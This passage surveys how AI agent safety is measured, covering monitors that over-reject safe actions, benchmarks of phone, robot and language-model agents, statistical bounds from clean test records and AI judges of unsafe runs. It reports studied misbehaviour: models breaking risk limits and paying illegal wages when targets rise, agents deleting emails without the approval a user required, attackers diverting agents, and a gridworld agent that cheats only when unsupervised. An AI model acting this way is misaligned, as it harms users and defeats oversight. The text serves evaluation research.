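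They therefore report success and failure separately. They also measure needless caution as the share of survivable actions that a monitor rejects, where an action is survivable if the best available policy could still have kept the car safe afterwards. This measure is also misleading on its own. Llama-3.1-70B rejected only 3 per cent of survivable actions, but it approved almost everything and identified only 5 per cent of unrecoverable actions. GPT-5 with minimal thinking identified 92 per cent of unrecoverable actions, but it also rejected 94 per cent of survivable ones.

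An agent may also avoid harm because it is too incompetent to cause any. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a page that demands payment before a download, and recorded whether each agent's next action was safe, unsafe or ineffective.

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful |
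|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

AutoGLM scored 90.5 per cent on harmlessness, compared with Gemini's 89.6, but it usually tapped in the wrong place, left the page or did something else irrelevant. Tang and colleagues warn that this kind of harmlessness may disappear as an agent becomes more capable. Their test doesn't measure foresight because they chose moments when the danger was only one action away.

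### Tests that end before the danger arrives

Now suppose the pump breaks after 1,000 fast steps. A tester runs each controller for a fixed time and adds up the rewards without discounting.

| Length of test | Total for fast | Total for slow | Breakdown observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 1,000 | 500 | no |
| 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 1,000 | yes, at the last step |
| 2,000 steps | 2,000 | 2,000 | yes |
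| 3,000 steps | 2,000 | 3,000 | yes |

After 500 steps, the fast controller seems twice as good as the slow one and just as safe, although its pump is already certain to break. A 1,000-step test reveals the breakdown, but the slow controller's total reward doesn't overtake the fast one's until after step 2,000.

The countdown in the test needs to be as long as the real pump's. At γ = 0.99 and with no penalty, a controller runs the pump slowly if the breakdown is ten steps away but fast if it is 1,000 steps away, so it would pass a shortened test and then break the real pump.

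If the tester knows the safe set, the test can be short, because entering an irrecoverable state counts as a failure even before the catastrophe happens. Otherwise, the tester can hand control to the safest available policy at the end of the agent's run and continue until the system fails or reaches a clearly safe state. This takes a few seconds of braking for a car and the rest of the countdown for the pump.

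### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent episodes without a failure. If its true probability of failure is p per episode, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, a tester can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean record of 3,000 episodes therefore supports a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but no lower. If a car fails on 0.1 per cent of trips and makes two trips a day, it has a 52 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean episodes, and a single failure among them raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

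Most published tests are much smaller. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated each trained policy in 128 episodes, so even a perfect record could not rule out a failure rate of 2.3 per cent. Their simulator is fast enough to support much stronger claims. It runs at up to about a million steps per second, so 3 million episodes of 1,000 steps would take 50 minutes. An older simulator, which they measured at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, would need between two and twelve days. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world, and tests on real cars or patients are far slower.

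The bound also applies to only one trained policy, because another training run of the same method may produce an agent that behaves differently. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times and found two tasks on which the first three runs had happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were.

### Searching for failures

Testers can check for rare catastrophes by creating the conditions in which failure is most likely. Suppose 1 per cent of a car's trips are on wet roads. If the car completes 3,000 test trips on wet roads without a failure, its failure rate there is below 0.1 per cent, so wet-road failures happen on fewer than one in 100,000 of all its trips. If the tester chose trips at random, it would take about 300,000 to include 3,000 on wet roads. Dry roads need a separate test, and the method can't cover a condition that nobody has thought of.

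Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, looked for failures by gradually making a task harder to complete within the rules. Their benchmark, EconSafeBench, gives language models economic roles such as managing investments or setting wages. In one test, eight models with memory of earlier periods managed a portfolio for 30 periods under a limit on risky holdings. The researchers raised the target return every ten periods, until no permitted trade could reach it. In matched control runs, the target never changed.

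None of the eight models broke the limit in the first ten periods. They broke it in an average of 87.5 per cent of their decisions in the next ten periods and 84.0 per cent in the last ten. The control runs had no violations. Neither a ten-period test nor a 30-period test with a constant target would therefore have revealed any violations. In the wage-setting test, violations began only in the last ten periods, when the target labour cost fell below the legal minimum wage. Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages.

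Testing only with malicious requests would have missed the problem. In a separate set of single decisions about the same kind of investment limit, every model refused when a user asked it to break the limit. But when they had only a return target and nobody asked them to break any rule, two models broke the limit in 92 and 94 per cent of cases.

The search can also be automated. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents an attacking program that watches another agent work and adapts its plan to divert the agent from the user's goal. The program's attacks succeeded nearly twice as often as comparable attacks from two earlier benchmarks. Withstanding a weak attacker may therefore be little evidence that an agent is safe. A strong attacker's success rate also does not measure how often the agent would fail in ordinary use, because the attacker chooses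 the conditions.

### Simulated worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early set of safety tests, which are puzzles on grids of up to 10 × 10 squares. The agent learns from a visible reward, but the testers score it with a hidden performance function that counts both safety and task completion. An agent that does nothing can therefore score lower than one that completes the task unsafely.

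In one puzzle, the agent does best by giving up a small immediate reward. It earns 50 for reaching a gold coin and loses 1 per step. It can drink a flask of whisky on the way, which earns 5 immediately but makes it act at random 90 per cent of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. This delay lowers the visible reward, so an agent that estimates values accurately skips the whisky without any safety method. In the puzzle with the pushable box, however, only the hidden score includes the penalty of 10 for pushing the box into a corner, so the agent needs a reason other than the visible reward to take the longer path.

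In a third puzzle, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, even while it is learning. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. This tests safe exploration but hardly tests foresight, because the robot only has to check its next step. It moves one square at a time and can always go from one dry square to another. Every episode in the set of puzzles ends after at most 100 steps, so disasters that take longer can't occur.

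Leike and colleagues also built a puzzle in which the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present. An agent that takes the shortcut only when unobserved would pass every supervised test, so running more of them would not reveal the problem. Leike and colleagues compare this to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

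They trained two standard algorithms 20 times on each puzzle and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs to reduce noise in the results. That may help when comparing how well algorithms learn, but in a safety test the discarded runs could matter most.

In November 2019, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* moved such tests from grids to simulated robots. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe its 18 main environments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The environments keep reward and safety costs separate, and their layout changes in every episode so that an agent can't pass by memorising a route. The researchers recommend reporting the final policy's return, whether it stays within its cost limits, and the average cost over all of training. They also trained ordinary agents that ignored costs, to check that good performance didn't automatically produce safe behaviour.

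Safety Gymnasium, which Oh and colleagues used to test their safety filters, is its successor. They describe its purpose as testing whether an agent can learn the best task policy without sacrificing safety during training. Several related collections cover other kinds of task:

- Bullet Safety Gym includes cars and drones but has shorter episodes, according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which leaves even less time for delayed harm.
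- Safe-Control-Gym has a pole balanced on a cart and several flying robots, which can reach irrecoverable states because they have momentum. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers it the most suitable benchmark.
- *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) has planning problems from industry, with explicit safety costs.

CRAX, the newest of these, has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 cases. Tomilin and colleagues counted a method as safe in a case if its average cost per episode stayed below 25, and as the winner if it earned the most reward of the safe methods. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 cases but won only two. P3O won eight but was safe in only 17. PPO also won two, even though it ignores costs, so a method could win those two cases without taking safety into account.

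These robot benchmarks can measure how much reward an agent gives up to reduce its costs, but they are a much weaker test of whether it avoids distant catastrophe. In most of the navigation and walking tasks, the robot incurs a cost when it touches a hazard or breaks a speed limit, and this happens soon after the action that caused it. The robot can usually carry on afterwards, and an average cost of 24 counts as safe. An agent could do well on all these benchmarks and still run a pump fast if the resulting breakdown were 1,000 steps away.

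### Long tasks for language-model agents

Language-model agents now carry out tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, and a user may state a safety rule long before it matters. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long conversation about other things, the user asks the agent to continue, and it starts deleting emails without approval. The paper calls this failure Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns (GHOST).

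Their benchmark, SCARBench, contains 103 such scenarios, involving email, files, money and other areas. Each has four versions, with a short or a long history and with the rule repeated or not when the task resumes. A long history has 56 to 160 turns and about 6,000 tokens. Nobody attacks or tricks the agent. A GHOST event occurs when the agent completes the long version safely if the user repeats the rule, but unsafely if the rule appears only in the history.

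In the table below, the last column divides the GHOST rate by the rate of safe completion with the rule repeated.

| Model | Safe completion, rule repeated | GHOST rate | Share of those safe completions that became unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 11.5% | 13% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 88.2% | 9.1% | 10% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.3% | 8.9% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.6% | 8.7% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 75.7% | 6.8% | 9% |
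| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.5% | 27.8% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 8.5% | 65% |

Llama-3.1-8B's lower GHOST rate does not show that it is safer than GPT-5.5. Llama rarely completed a task safely even with the rule repeated, so there were few tasks in which a GHOST event could occur. In those tasks, it usually forgot the rule.

Shen and colleagues also tested a defence that puts the relevant rules back into the agent's context and checks each action before the agent takes it. With this defence, GPT-5.5 had no GHOST events in 515 pairs of runs. If the pairs were independent, this would put the rate below 0.6 per cent. But the pairs came from 103 scenarios with five repetitions each. If repetitions of a scenario tend to turn out the same way, the evidence is closer to 103 independent tests, which would only put the rate below 2.9 per cent.

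SCARBench puts a long conversation before the action, but the harm from deleting the emails is immediate. A one-step check with the right rule can prevent it. The agent also gives up little by acting safely, since GPT-5.5's safe completions rose from 76.3 to 94.0 per cent with the defence. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an agent remembers a rule, not whether it will give up something valuable to obey it.

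*AgentDoG2* introduces ATBench-Pro, which tests judges instead of agents. The judge reads a finished run and decides whether the agent did anything unsafe. The evidence may be spread over many steps, as when an agent obtains temporary access and never gives it up. The benchmark contains 1,000 runs, with an average of 49 tool calls and about 57,500 tokens each. AI generated the runs, and human experts audited them.

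Accuracy is a poor guide to these results because about 60 per cent of the runs are safe. The developers also report an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe runs a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Together, the two scores imply roughly the following rates:

| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 83.4% | 63% | 3% |
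| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.2% | 85% | 19% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.7% | 98% | 61% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |

The most accurate AI judge missed more than a third of the unsafe runs. LlamaGuard3-8B caught none but was still right about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol caught almost every unsafe run but also flagged most of the safe ones, so it was barely more accurate. Different judges could therefore give very different failure rates for the same agent.

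### Rule-breaking and reward given up

None of these language-model benchmarks measures how much reward an agent gives up to stay safe. ATBench-Pro labels a run safe whether the agent refused the task or finished it properly. *JANUS* (2026) uses two other benchmarks of long tasks, AgentLAB and LPS-Bench, and its main measure for both is how often attacks succeed. An agent that refused every request would score perfectly on that measure. SCARBench separates safe completion from safe inaction, but it doesn't compare the value of the best safe result with that of the best unsafe one.

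*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) scores each run separately for safety and helpfulness. The two scores show when an agent becomes safer by doing less. They don't show how much helpfulness the agent had to give up to be safe, because that would require knowing how helpful a safe agent could have been.

In EconSafeBench, reward conflicts with safety because an agent that obeys the investment limit has to miss its target. Ling and colleagues calculate the violation rate only from cases in which the agent acts, so an agent can't improve its score by abstaining. They report how often agents break the rules, but not how much return agents would lose by obeying them. To measure that loss, a tester could calculate the best achievable return in the same simulated market with and without the limit, and compare each agent's return with both.
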